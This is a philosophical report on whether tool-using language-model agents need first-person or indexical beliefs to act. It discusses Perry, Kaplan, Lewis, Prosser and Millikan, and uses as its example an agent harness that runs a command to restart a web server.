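# Whether tool-using AI agents need indexical beliefs to act

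## What an indexical belief is and how a tool-using agent works

An indexical is an expression such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Since the work of Hector-Neri Castañeda in the 1960s and John Perry in the 1970s, many philosophers have held that these words express a kind of belief that people cannot act without. Others think that the words are just convenient, and that action depends instead on how an agent is connected to its surroundings. The dispute used to be about people, but it now also applies to programs that use a language model to run commands and edit files. An engineer can look up at least some of the connections between such a program and its surroundings.

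### The shopper with the torn sack

The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and followed it round a tall counter, hoping to warn the shopper whose sack had torn that sugar was spilling out. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his own cart.

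Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. He then came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and this new belief seems to explain why he stopped. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. Perry points out that "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his behaviour equally well, given the further belief "I am de Gaulle". Even if he thought of himself as the one bearded philosopher in any Safeway west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also be wrong. If he had shaved that morning and forgotten, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

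Perry then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees his reflection, takes it for the other shopper, points, and says truly, "He is making a mess." He now has a true belief about himself, but it only makes him push his cart faster. The belief that stopped him was about himself *as* himself, which is called a first-person belief or, in the philosopher David Lewis's term, a belief *de se*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares a person who lacks such a belief to someone who can draw the whole map of the world but cannot place the "you are here" arrow on it. Lewis's own example is a pair of gods who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is. Perry's example for time is a professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon, but at noon sits motionless in his office until he comes to believe that it starts *now*.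 This is a present-tense belief, or belief *de nunc*.

Perry writes that replacing the indexical destroys the explanation, or at least makes it depend on certain assumptions. The second result is much less serious. Most everyday explanations of what people do depend on unstated assumptions, and we don't usually call them failures for that reason.

Why should "I" be so hard to replace? Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, gives the account of the word that most later writers start from. An indexical, for Kaplan, is a word whose referent depends on the context of use and whose meaning is a rule for finding that referent. He calls the rule the word's *character*. The character of "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer, and it is the same for everybody who knows English. What the word contributes to the thing said on a given occasion is its *content*, and the content of "I" is simply the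 person who uses it. If Kaplan says on Monday "I was insulted yesterday" and a friend utters the same words on Tuesday, the character is the same but the content differs, since one remark concerns Kaplan and Sunday and the other concerns the friend and Monday. Kaplan treats both kinds of meaning as functions:

- character: contexts → contents
- content: circumstances → extensions

A context supplies a speaker, a time and a place. A circumstance is a way the world might be, usually at a time. An expression's extension is what it picks out in a circumstance (a person for a name, true or false for a sentence). The character of "I" takes each context to the speaker in it. This fixes the content, which picks out that same person in every circumstance.

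Kaplan uses the distinction to explain what changes in cases like the shopper's. A man sees, reflected in a window, someone whose pants appear to be on fire. He may think "his pants are on fire" or "my pants are on fire". If the reflection is his own, the two thoughts have the same content, but he will behave very differently depending on which he has. Kaplan therefore follows Perry in tying action to character. Perry separates the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. All the shoppers who have ever been ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each of them to look in his cart, although there is no single thing they all believe.

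Two believers can also be in the same internal state and believe different things. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing and brain states an experimenter keeps exactly matched. Each says, "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so their beliefs differ. This is a thought experiment for people, but anyone can do it with software by starting two copies of one program and giving them the same input.

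Kaplan also holds that a speaker needs to know little to use words like "I," "here" and "now." A kidnapped heiress locked in the trunk of a car, with no idea where she is or what time it is, can think "It is quiet here now." Her "here" and "now" still refer to that place and time, because the rules for those words determine what they refer to. Correct use of "I" is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a speaker knows much about who or where it is.

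### One request through a tool-using agent

A language model on its own produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a program called a harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns their results. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function and gives its arguments. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own". The model writes a request, and the developer's code carries it out, or Anthropic's servers do for certain tools such as web search. For a tool the developer has written, the model receives a description of the inputs and later the result, but never the code that runs.

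Suppose a user types "restart the web server" to such an agent on a machine that runs nginx, a common web server program. The order has no subject and doesn't identify which server to restart.

Before the model runs, the harness assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the shell tool's permissions, and a short message giving the working directory and the type of shell, followed by the user's message. Without a shell or similar tool on the list, the model could respond only with advice. The message about the environment gives the agent's location impersonally, as a path on a disk. But the path is labeled "cwd", short for "current working directory", and "current" is an indexical, so the label in effect identifies the path as where the model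 is now.

The model then produces its response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude request shell commands, gives an example in which a user asks for a list of the Python files in a directory. The response contains a sentence beginning "I'll list all Python files" and a tool call with the command `ls *.py`. The response to our request would be similar, with a sentence such as "I'll restart the web server" and the command `systemctl restart nginx`, where `systemctl` is the Linux program that starts and stops services. The word "I" appears only in the sentence, since the command has no subject. The output does specify the type of action and names its object, nginx rather than the database. The model could also get the object wrong. Anthropic's tool accepts a second kind of call, `restart: true`, which kills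 the shell session and opens a clean one, so a model that made this call would restart its own shell instead of the web server.

The harness determines which machine's nginx restarts. It takes the command out of the tool call, checks it against any rules the developer has written, and passes it to a shell process that it started itself. (The rules can block the command. Anthropic's sample list of permitted commands has nine entries and doesn't include `systemctl`, so a harness that used the list would return an error.) The command runs on the machine where that shell runs, with the permissions of the shell's account. The same text sent to a harness on another machine would restart a different web server. Neither the user nor the model has to specify the machine, provided that the shell is already on the right one.

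The harness then sends the shell's output back to the model. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, every call has an identifier, which the harness uses to match the result to the call. If the model has made several calls at once, the identifier shows which call produced which result. `systemctl` normally prints nothing when a restart succeeds, so the model may well ask to run `systemctl status nginx` as a check, and the harness runs that command and returns its output in the same way. The harness sends the whole conversation with each request because the interface to the model stores nothing between requests. The shell session stays open on the developer's side, and the transcript keeps a record of what the agent has done so far.

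The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, perhaps "I've restarted the web server." Whether that is true depends on the state of nginx. Anthropic makes the same point about a flight-booking agent, whose message "Your flight has been booked" is false if the database has no reservation. Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the speaker or writer, and it is not obvious who that is here. The model wrote the message, but the model, harness and shell restarted the server together. They did so without anyone having to decide which of them "I" refers to.

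### Four things an agent might need

Perry in the supermarket can say "I", can recognise himself, sees the shelves from where he stands, and ends up with a first-person belief. These are easy to confuse because a person normally has all of them together, but a tool-using agent may have some and lack others.

*Why Are Indexicals Essential?* (Prosser 2015) defends a version of the view that action needs something of the kind indexicals express, and explicitly makes this a claim about mental states. Prosser argues that we can easily imagine a language without indexicals such as "I", and that it is not plausible that its speakers would be unable to move. The restart example also supports this, since nginx would still restart if someone deleted the sentence "I'll restart the web server" from the model's output before the harness processed it.

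An agent's inner symbol for itself is different from an indexical belief. I will call anything inside an agent that stands for that agent a self-representation, whether or not it works like the word "I".

When Perry saw himself in the mirrors, his belief about "he" was about Perry, but it did not make him stop. A similar gap can be measured in language models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models with downloadable weights the same text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. In 13 models, the internal states distinguished the model's own message from the other two, but only seven of those models could also identify who had written it. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. No model recognised its own messages without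 this internal distinction, and when the researchers overwrote the part of the internal state that carries it, recognition disappeared in every case they tried.

The mark can affect what a model does as well as what it reports. Li and colleagues had models play a number-guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message, though nobody asked the models who wrote it. Editing the mark shifted which side the model played. This is good evidence that models use a self-representation in some tasks, but a thin one. The mark sorts messages by role, and it attaches even to text the model never generated if the conversation presents that text as the model's own. It doesn't identify a machine or a running process.

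An agent might instead use deictic representation, which represents things by their present relation to what the agent is doing. Prosser describes a creature that lives on a line and eats objects by shooting out its tongue when one is a metre away. An outside observer would normally need to know both the creature's position and the object's to predict the strike. The creature needs only the distance, which it could get from the return time of an echo, and it need not represent itself at all. Similarly, Perry's Z-landers never leave Z-land or think about anywhere else, so they say "it is raining now" and have no use for "here". The command `ls *.py` is somewhat similar because it lists the matching files in the shell's current directory, although there the relation to a place belongs to the shell and the model need not represent it. Prosser warns against confusing deictic representation with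 indexicality. "Left" and "near" relate things to a person, but on Prosser's view they do not change their reference by a rule about who is speaking, as "I" does.

That leaves first-person belief, the kind Perry acquired when he stopped. Prosser uses an undemanding notion of belief, on which something believes that *p* if assuming so helps to explain what it does. This is enough to raise the question, though some readers will object that a language model has no beliefs of any sort. By this standard, it is reasonable to say that the model in the example believed that nginx was the web server. It is much less clear that we gain anything by adding that it believed "I am the one who should restart it".

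This report distinguishes the four terms because an argument for one is often not an argument for the others. The essential indexical thesis is that action, or a large class of actions, is impossible without indexical beliefs. Prosser defends it for a class of actions that humans commonly perform, but denies that indexicality as such is what matters. Ruth Millikan rejects the thesis, as do Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes the dispute with Cappelen and Dever as being about whether an explanation of an action must be incomplete if it cites no indexical thought.

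The restart suggests one way it might be complete. Wiring determined which machine was restarted, where "wiring" means the fixed connections from an agent's inner states to its sensors, tools and motors, as opposed to what those states represent. A defender of the thesis can answer that the wiring worked only because a person with thoughts of the form "I want it to run here" had set up the harness in the right place. Or the defender can say that restarting a server is too simple a case, and that the need for a first-person belief becomes clear when an agent has to find out which of several things it is, as Perry did. The remaining questions are which of the four, if any, action needs, and how far wiring can replace it.

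## The case that action needs first-person belief

Perry's story about the sugar makes it plausible that he stopped because he came to believe something about himself as himself. The essential indexical thesis makes the stronger claim that no other kind of state could produce such an action, and a good explanation of one action doesn't establish that.

The thesis is easiest to defend as a claim about the mental states that common actions require, rather than about language or all possible actions. On this version, an agent could know everything in an ideal encyclopedia and still be unable to pick up a cup on purpose, because it would lack the mental state that people normally express by saying "I", "here" or "now".

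### Two hikers and a bear

Perry had already linked action to first-person thinking in *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), two years before the supermarket story. Near the end of that paper he asks why anyone should care how a person grasps a fact, as long as the person grasps it. He offers only the barest suggestion of an answer.

Suppose two hikers, John and David, each think "A bear is about to attack me". Their thoughts concern different people, and one may be right while the other is wrong, but both roll up in a ball and keep as still as possible. If instead both believe that a bear is about to attack John, John rolls up in a ball and David runs for help. Perry concludes that to explain and predict what people do, we should sort them by how they think of a fact (the "sense" they entertain, in his terms) and not by which fact it is.

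The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as an argument from difference, and notes that such arguments have the advantage of using ordinary cases, without anyone who is omniscient or has lost his memory. But the argument depends on the premise that the hikers behave differently because they believe different things, and they differ in other ways too. John sees a bear coming at him, while David sees it from the side. John can protect himself by curling up, but the most David can do for John is fetch someone. So we could also say that they have the same belief and the same wish, and each does what he can about it. Cappelen and Dever build their alternative on this kind of description, and Dilip Ninan, Stephan Torre and José Luis Bermúdez have examined whether agents with the same beliefs can act differently. The case shows that "A bear is about to attack me" is a very useful state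 to attribute to people, but it leaves open whether an agent in some other state might curl up too.

### The god who does not know which god he is

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, invented a case meant to show that the belief Perry lacked in the supermarket was not just a belief in one more fact about the world. He starts from a view he had recently held himself, that people believe propositions and that a proposition is a set of possible worlds (complete ways that things might be). On this view, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to take one's own world to be among those where it does. Learning more about the world means ruling out more worlds.

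Lewis then imagines a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every true proposition, including that the god on the tallest mountain throws manna, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. If one of them found out which god he was, he would know more without having learned a new proposition.

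Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. The god who learns where he lives ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Beliefs about the world in general work the same way, since to believe that the glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

The formal version uses an idea that Lewis found in the philosopher W. V. Quine. A dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to be on a roof. Some possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Does the cat want that world? It depends on which cat it would be. The remedy is to mark an individual within each world, so that the basic unit is a pair ⟨w, i⟩ of a world and one of its inhabitants. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a time and uses triples.) This gives:

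- a proposition: a set of worlds
- the property that matches proposition P: every pair ⟨w, i⟩ for which w is in P
- an irreducibly first-person belief: a set that contains ⟨w, i⟩ but leaves out ⟨w, j⟩ for some other inhabitant j of the same world

The gods *a* and *b* know every proposition that is true in their world, *w*, but this still leaves each of them with two possibilities, ⟨w, a⟩ and ⟨w, b⟩. Any proposition that is true in *w* is compatible with both pairs, so no proposition can rule one out. Someone might object that there is a second world just like *w* except that the gods have changed places, and that the gods just don't know which world is theirs. Lewis replies that even if they knew this too, each god still wouldn't know which of the two mountains in *w* he is on.

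This is a strong argument that first-person belief is a distinct kind of belief, but it is much weaker support for the claim that action needs such belief. In Lewis's story, one god throws manna and the other throws thunderbolts, and both act even though neither knows which of the two he throws.

Lewis comes closer to action with an example about choice. Perry had imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. In Lewis's version, Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one on the sixth floor at Stanford, who has to go down to get out, and one on a low floor of Harvard's Widener Library, who has to go up. Each may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes eight cases. If both go down, only the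 Stanford man escapes, so that world is good or bad for Lingens depending on who he is. A theory that scores only whole worlds therefore can't determine what he should do. Scoring each pair of world and person solves the problem. If he is 70 percent confident that he is the Stanford man, for example, going down gives him a 70 percent chance of getting out, and going up gives him 30 percent. Lewis points out that the rest of decision theory can stay as it was.

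An agent that has to choose while unsure which of several individuals it is needs to distinguish possibilities within a single world. It doesn't follow that an agent without this uncertainty needs to. Lewis's theory that all belief is self-ascription doesn't settle the matter either, because on that theory "action requires first-person belief" amounts to "action requires belief", which his opponents could accept.

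Perry and Lewis also disagree about where the special feature of first-person belief lies. Perry's example is a madman called Heimson who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Perry holds that Hume and Heimson think in the same way but believe different things, while Lewis holds that they believe the same thing, since both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. Lewis thinks that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but is more complicated.

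Cara Spencer, in *Is there a problem of the essential indexical?* (2007), doubts that indexical belief has a special kind of content. Spencer argues that Perry's reasons for thinking so apply equally to beliefs that we express with proper names or words for natural kinds. For example, a reader can believe that Mark Twain wrote a certain novel and doubt that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man and no indexical is involved. If indexical belief has any special status, Spencer suggests, it is because agents cannot act without it. This version of the case does not require special content, but it depends entirely on the claim about action, which neither the hikers example nor the gods example establishes.

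### Prosser's regress

Prosser argues that humans commonly perform a class of actions, which he labels CA, that no agent can perform without an "egocentric" mental state. This is the kind of state that a use of "I", "here" or "now" normally indicates. Some indexicals aren't needed for action, such as a made-up word that refers to wherever Herman Cappelen is and whose reference shifts as he moves.

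Prosser writes "indicates" because he thinks the speaker doesn't strictly state the important belief. For example, someone thinks of a distant town, "It rains constantly there." She travels to it, thinking of it all the way, and on arrival thinks, "It rains constantly here." Her belief about the town's weather hasn't changed, but now she opens her umbrella. Prosser thinks she does this because she has gained a second belief, that the town is where she is.

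The word "I" involves a similar relation. Suppose Smith and Jones sit facing each other, and both want Smith's arm to go up. Smith can raise it, but Jones has to reach over and lift it. Smith also receives information through Smith's eyes and ears, and Jones doesn't. Prosser combines all such relations into one, the ι-relation (iota-relation), which each person bears only to himself or herself. It belongs to a wider family of relations between an agent and its surroundings that determine what the agent can do to which things, such as having something within reach.

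An agent with no awareness of its relations to the things around it could only thrash about and hope for the best, which even Lewis's gods could do. Most deliberate action requires more, such as deciding whether to reach with the left hand or the right, or whether to duck to get through a doorway. But the gods know every truth about who stands in which relation to what, so deliberate action must require knowing these relations in a way that the gods do not.

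Prosser calls a representation of a relation between an agent and something else "first-person redundant" if the agent can use it to act without separate information about itself. A creature that lives on a line, for example, needs to know only how far away its food is, so representing itself as well would not help it hunt. Weight can work the same way. When I lift a box, I can feel that it is heavy for me, but to judge whether it is heavy for you, I have to compare its weight with your strength.

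The regress then takes two pieces of notation:

- R(S, o): S stands in relation R to object o, and the representation of S is needed, as it would be for any other object
- R({S}, o): the same relation, but the representation of S is redundant

Suppose Smith wants a cup and represents its location only as R₁(Smith, cup), "the cup is to Smith's left". Jones could have the same representation, and if he wanted Smith to pick up the cup, he would have to do something to Smith. Smith is in the same position, so he too must act on Smith, and for this he needs to represent some relation R₂ between himself and Smith. If he represents it as R₂(Smith, Smith), Jones could again have the same representation, and Smith needs a further relation R₃ to use it. This continues until he reaches a representation that is first-person redundant. Ordinarily he has one from the start, because he sees the cup *to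 the left*.

Prosser thinks that a few people, such as Ian Waterman, may act on things by first acting on themselves. At 19, Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position from the neck down, although he was not paralysed. With great difficulty, he learned to compensate by watching where his limbs were.

On this account, action needs an egocentric state, but one that is, in Prosser's words, "not indexical in any important way", since "to the left" is not an indexical. Indexicals are linked to this state because the rules for "I", "here" and "now" pick out exactly the things whose relations to the speaker matter for acting.

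Prosser also leaves room for an agent that acts without any such state. He imagines a god outside space who has a name for every particular thing and acts by describing how the world is to be, much as one can specify a move in chess. If the result followed by magic, these actions would fall outside CA. But Prosser has doubts even about this case, because describing the desired state is itself something the god does, and it might require some awareness of the ι-relation. A god who wanted to move A towards B, instead of B towards A, would also have to know which act of will moves which. A language model that writes `systemctl restart nginx` resembles this god in one respect, since it names an object and a change and leaves the movements to something else. In the model's case that is a harness rather than magic, so we can examine how it carries out the command.

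### Where the looking-up ends

The regress is a good argument that an agent cannot always find out who it is before it moves. At some point a state has to lead to movement without the agent first working out whose movement it is. Prosser's claim that this state is a special kind of mental representation is harder to accept.

The weak step is the inference from "Jones could have that too" to "Smith is in no better position than Jones". Two people in the same representational state may still differ in what the state is connected to, since each person's states are connected to his own arm. If Smith's nervous system were wired so that the thought "the cup is to Smith's left" sent his left arm out, he would get the cup without needing R₂, while Jones could have the same thought and get nothing.

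A plainer case is a software restart command that names its machine, such as `ssh web-03 systemctl restart nginx`, where `ssh` is a program that runs commands on another computer. The network translates "web-03" into an address, and a process on the computer at that address restarts nginx. The process does this without looking up which computer it is on, so adding a belief about its location at this step would explain nothing.

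Prosser anticipates part of this. He writes that his argument would still go through if the representations were "sub-personal", meaning states of some mechanism in the agent that the agent isn't aware of, and that nothing depends on whether we call them beliefs. Given his undemanding notion of belief, he could also say that Smith's wired-up thought already counts as first-person redundant, because Smith uses it without checking anything about himself. That may be so, but the thesis then comes close to saying that some state must lead to action directly, which probably no one would deny.

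Prosser's remarks about the god who moves objects at will suggest a better reply. If the wrong object moved, the god would have been mistaken, and "the possibility of error implies representation." The creature on the line can also make mistakes, since its tongue will miss if an echo comes back late. So the last link in the creature's chain does seem to represent something, namely the distance to the food. The same test gives much less support to the idea that this link represents the creature. The creature can be wrong about how far away the food is, but nothing in its state specifies whose distance this is, so it can't get that wrong. If a surgeon connected it to the ears of a second creature further down the line, it would strike at the wrong moments, but we would naturally blame the surgery and not a false belief about who it was. Prosser doesn't claim that representation requires the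 possibility of error. Still, if the creature's build already ensures that the distance is its own, a belief about itself would add nothing.

The regress, then, supports the claim that actions that depend on where things are need deictic representation, along with fixed connections that tie the representation to the right body. A belief of the form "I am S" becomes important in a narrower range of cases, where the agent receives information about itself in an impersonal form. In the supermarket, for example, Perry learned about a shopper from a trail on the floor and had to connect that shopper with the cart in his own hands.

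In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says he never claimed that an inner indexical was essential to the belief that moves an agent. He meant that a speaker's use of an indexical can give a listener information that other words for the same thing would not. To illustrate the agent's side, he describes a man in a bar who sees a waiter put a full mug of beer on his table. The man learns something about himself, that he has a beer in front of him, and he reaches out and drinks it. Perry holds that this needs no inner word for the man or for the present moment. Seeing is a way of finding out what is in front of whoever is looking, and the reaching movement is a way for anyone with arms and lips to get a drink. Another person making the same movement in another bar would get a different beer.

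### An agent that cannot understand "I"

If action needed first-person belief and machines could not have any, machines could not act. Buechner (2025) defends something close to the second premise in an article in *Information* about when people have good reason to distrust artificial agents. One of Buechner's main premises is that nobody can program an artificial agent with a self, or even with a simulation of one. The other, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that people understand "I" and "me" only because they are directly acquainted with their own selves. It follows that an artificial agent with the description D can know that D has done something, but not that it is D. Giving it the equation "me = D" doesn't help, because it cannot understand "me".

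Buechner leaves the full argument that a machine cannot have a self to a forthcoming book. The article does argue that simulating something requires a detailed account of it, and that we have no such account of the self. By itself, this better supports the conclusion that we cannot yet simulate a self than the conclusion that we never could. The premise from Kripke is also open to dispute, since Kaplan's rule for "I" does not seem to require acquaintance with a self.

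Even if Buechner is right, it doesn't follow that artificial agents cannot act, and Buechner doesn't say that it does. An agent A that deals with another agent B can follow the instructions "Satisfy A's goals" and "Satisfy B's wants" without knowing that it is A. Buechner also grants that a programmer could handle the spilt sugar by telling an agent to act in certain ways whenever a description that fits it enters its store of knowledge. For example, a shopping robot called unit 12 could be programmed to stop and check its sack if the shop announces that unit 12 is spilling sugar. The impersonal name then makes the right robot act, and the regress ends without any understanding of "I".

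Buechner objects that programmers cannot foresee every situation. The article compares this to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action will change without checking everything it might change. A room with 20 objects, each with five features, has 100 features and so 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of them. Buechner suggests that humans get round such problems partly by using indexicals, because once Perry knows that *he* is spilling the sugar, he knows what to do. But the indexical probably doesn't supply most of what he needs to know. Knowing what to do about a torn sack takes general knowledge of sacks, sugar and supermarkets, and unit 12 could apply the same knowledge once the announcement had been linked to its own cart. Language models pick up a lot of this knowledge in training, so their designers don't have to list the situations in advance.

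Buechner also raises a more specific danger, that a bug or sabotage might make agent A reason as though it were agent B, conclude that B should do the job, and leave it undone. This could certainly happen to agents that keep track of themselves and others by name, but only an agent that represents itself can make this mistake. An agent whose instruction is "restart the web server", with no name attached, could restart the wrong server, but it could not mistake itself for another agent and so leave the job undone.

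## Millikan: a self-name with a special role, not an indexical

Suppose a shopping robot checks its sack whenever the shop announces that "unit 12" is spilling sugar. The robot's name for itself works differently from the other names it uses, because it sets the robot's own arms and wheels going. Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher known for a biological theory of meaning, thinks something similar is true of people. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990, later expanded), she accepts Perry's point that some thoughts about oneself lead to action in a way that no ordinary name or description could. But she denies that those thoughts are indexical. She thinks they are special because of their role in a person's psychology, which has nothing to do with the rule that gives the word "I" its reference.

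### Why the rule for "I" does not guide action

Each use, or token, of an indexical refers to whatever stands in a certain relation to that token. Millikan calls this the word's indexical adapting relation. "I" refers to whatever produced the token, "you" to the person addressed, and "here" to what is near the place the token came from. This is close to Kaplan's character, restated as a relation between a word and a thing.

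An indexical token is related both to its referent and to its reader. If indexicals helped people get their bearings, the reader could combine these two relations to learn something useful about where the referent is or what she can do to it. Millikan's counterexample is an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome." The reader knows that Alvin wrote the word "I" and that she is holding the card. But the two relations have what Millikan calls "no vector sum", so she can't work out from them how she is related to Alvin, who might be in Rome, back in Barcelona, or at her door.

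The same is true of a token inside the reader's head. If your thoughts of the novelist Iris Murdoch were indexicals that referred to whoever caused the first of them, you could understand this and still have no idea how to get a letter to her. Many philosophers hold that a visual experience refers to whatever caused it, but knowing that an object is the cause doesn't help you reach for it either. An object seen through a set of trick mirrors causes the experience without being where it seems to be. According to Millikan, people can usually reach for what they see because the experience varies systematically with the object's distance and direction, which would be true whether or not the experience was also an indexical.

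Millikan also argues that the relations people need for action are not the ones that fix the reference of indexicals. Someone crossing a stream, for example, has to compare its width with how far they can jump, but no indexical refers to a stream because the speaker can jump across it. Some actions don't require perception. If a guard tells a prisoner that the trigger for the cell door is directly under his left index finger, the prisoner needs only to know how to press down with that finger.

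These arguments make a good case that being indexical is not what makes a thought useful for action. They are compatible with Prosser's account, which explains why "I", "here" and "now" in particular go along with action without appealing to indexicality as such.

Millikan also separates indexicality from action because a hearer can't learn from an indexical what it refers to, but has to know already. A cry of "here" in the dark doesn't help someone who is deaf in one ear and can't tell where sounds come from. Perry had imagined a postcard with an illegible signature and postmark that reads "I am having a good time now", and said that it is true if whoever wrote it was having a good time when they wrote it. Millikan thinks that this describes only what the reader knows about English. The card was meant to convey something about a particular person, and the reader doesn't learn it.

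### The active self-name

An obvious objection is that if Ruth Millikan (RM) is hiking and hears that a bear is near Ruth Millikan, then to act on the news she must know that the bear is near *her*, which surely takes an "I" thought. Millikan grants part of this. She calls it trivial that if she reacts to news about RM differently from news about anyone else, her inner representation of RM must have some unique connection with her dispositions to act. But she asks what this know-how has to do with indexicality.

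She writes this inner representation as "@RM" and calls it her active self-name. It stands for a person whose behaviour she knows how to bring about directly. She can raise RM's arm without first doing anything else to RM, which she can't do with anyone else's arm. She may also have ordinary names and descriptions of the same person, but these don't guide her actions in this way until she recognises that they name the person she thinks of as @RM. Similarly, somebody can know things about Cicero and things about Tully without realising that they are one man. On this account, Perry in the supermarket already had an active self-name, and what changed was that he connected "the shopper with the torn sack" to it.

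Millikan argues that @RM is not an indexical, even if it refers to whoever is thinking it. For her, a thought is indexical only if its context determines its referent *and* the thinker has to use that context to identify the referent. Identifying a thought's referent mostly means knowing which other thoughts to combine that thought with. If Alvin says "I am tired" and Bruno says "I am hungry", a listener must check who is speaking before concluding that anyone is both. Millikan can combine "@RM is tired" with "@RM is hungry" without checking anything, because she takes thoughts containing the same name to be about the same person.

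An indexical's reference should also vary with its context, and the only context that could matter here is whose head the thought is in. But Millikan never encounters @RM in other people's heads and has to work out whose it is. Even if all human minds used the same symbol for "myself", only God or a brain-reader would read it as an indexical. Millikan compares the symbol to the colour of a chameleon's back. An onlooker can work out from the colour what the chameleon has been sitting on, but the colour doesn't describe anything for the chameleon.

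This argument assumes that thoughts stay in the head that produced them. By convention, the name `localhost` refers to whichever computer a program is running on. A program that connects to `localhost` doesn't need to identify that computer, and it always reaches the same one unless the program is moved, so for that program the word works much as @RM does. An engineer reading logs from forty computers has to check where each log came from to know which computer `localhost` refers to, so for the engineer it works as an indexical. Language-model agents keep much of their working memory as text, which a person or another program can copy elsewhere. If one agent hands its notes to another, and the notes include "I have already restarted the server", the second agent is in the position of Alvin's reader. Millikan's conclusion therefore seems right only for a symbol that stays within the agent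 using it.

It is less clear whether language models have anything like an active self-name. The internal mark that Li and colleagues found in some models is a modest candidate, since editing it changed which side a model played in a guessing game. But the mark affected action through that game's rules, whereas @RM is connected to everything RM knows how to do.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

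Millikan also suggests that people probably don't use even @RM very often. She suspects that a person's intentions and expectations about their own future don't routinely represent the self. We need two more of her ideas to see how an intention could be about what *I* will do without containing anything that stands for me.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) begins with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use the list to decide what to buy, and if the bag doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what they bought. Someone else can use the same list as an inventory of the bag, and then a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and holds that some representations are both at once. She names these after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

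Her simplest case is a hen's food call. The call directs the chicks to the food, and it also describes, because it does them good only if there is food there. It leads the chicks directly to run over, without their having to infer this from a belief that there is food and a desire to eat. Similarly, a beaver's tail splash means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive, and a honey bee's dance represents both where there is nectar and where to fly. Millikan thinks that such representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal with only beliefs and desires would have to combine them by reasoning before either was of any use.

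Millikan's other idea is that what a representation means, whether it is a call or a dance, depends on its consumer, the system that uses it, rather than on its producer. A descriptive representation is true if the world is the way it must be for the consumer's use of it to do its job as designed. For example, my belief that the hall closet contains an umbrella can help me stay dry, as it is supposed to, only if the umbrella is there. "Designed" here includes design by natural selection, and a thing's job is whatever things of its kind have done that explains why the kind has lasted. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so on this kind of theory that is what the calls mean.

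On this account, a sign doesn't need a part that stands for something that never varies. The direction and length of a bee's dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, measured from the hive and relative to the sun. But no part of the dance stands for the hive, the sun or nectar. A bee can't change one part of the dance to give a direction relative to the moon or to warn of danger. The dance doesn't need parts for the hive, the sun or nectar because the bees that use it always start from the hive, steer by the sun and look for nectar.

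Millikan thinks that perception leaves out the perceiver in the same way. When she walks towards a church at the end of a square, what she sees varies with where the church is, but the point of view is always hers. She can imagine the square from the church steps, but she cannot perceive it from there. Intentions are also both descriptive and directive, since they guide what people do and give them a picture of the future to plan around. Millikan suggests that it would be wasteful for the brain to store that picture again as a belief. A person's intentions guide only her own limbs, so they don't need to name her. People often leave themselves out when they talk to themselves, as in "And now to bed", and leave out the other person when they give an order, as in "Close the door, please."

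The command `systemctl restart nginx` also has no subject, and the harness that runs it looks like a consumer in Millikan's sense. Millikan treats the mental counterpart of "now" similarly, as a thought whose own time of occurrence represents the time of an event.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that adding such two-sided representations to the core of theories like Millikan's implies that all representations are two-sided. This would undermine the contrast with pure beliefs and desires, which was a main reason for introducing two-sided representations. The objection may be a serious problem for Millikan's account of belief, but it affects her account of the self much less, because that account needs only the claim that a representation can leave out whatever is constant for the system that uses it.

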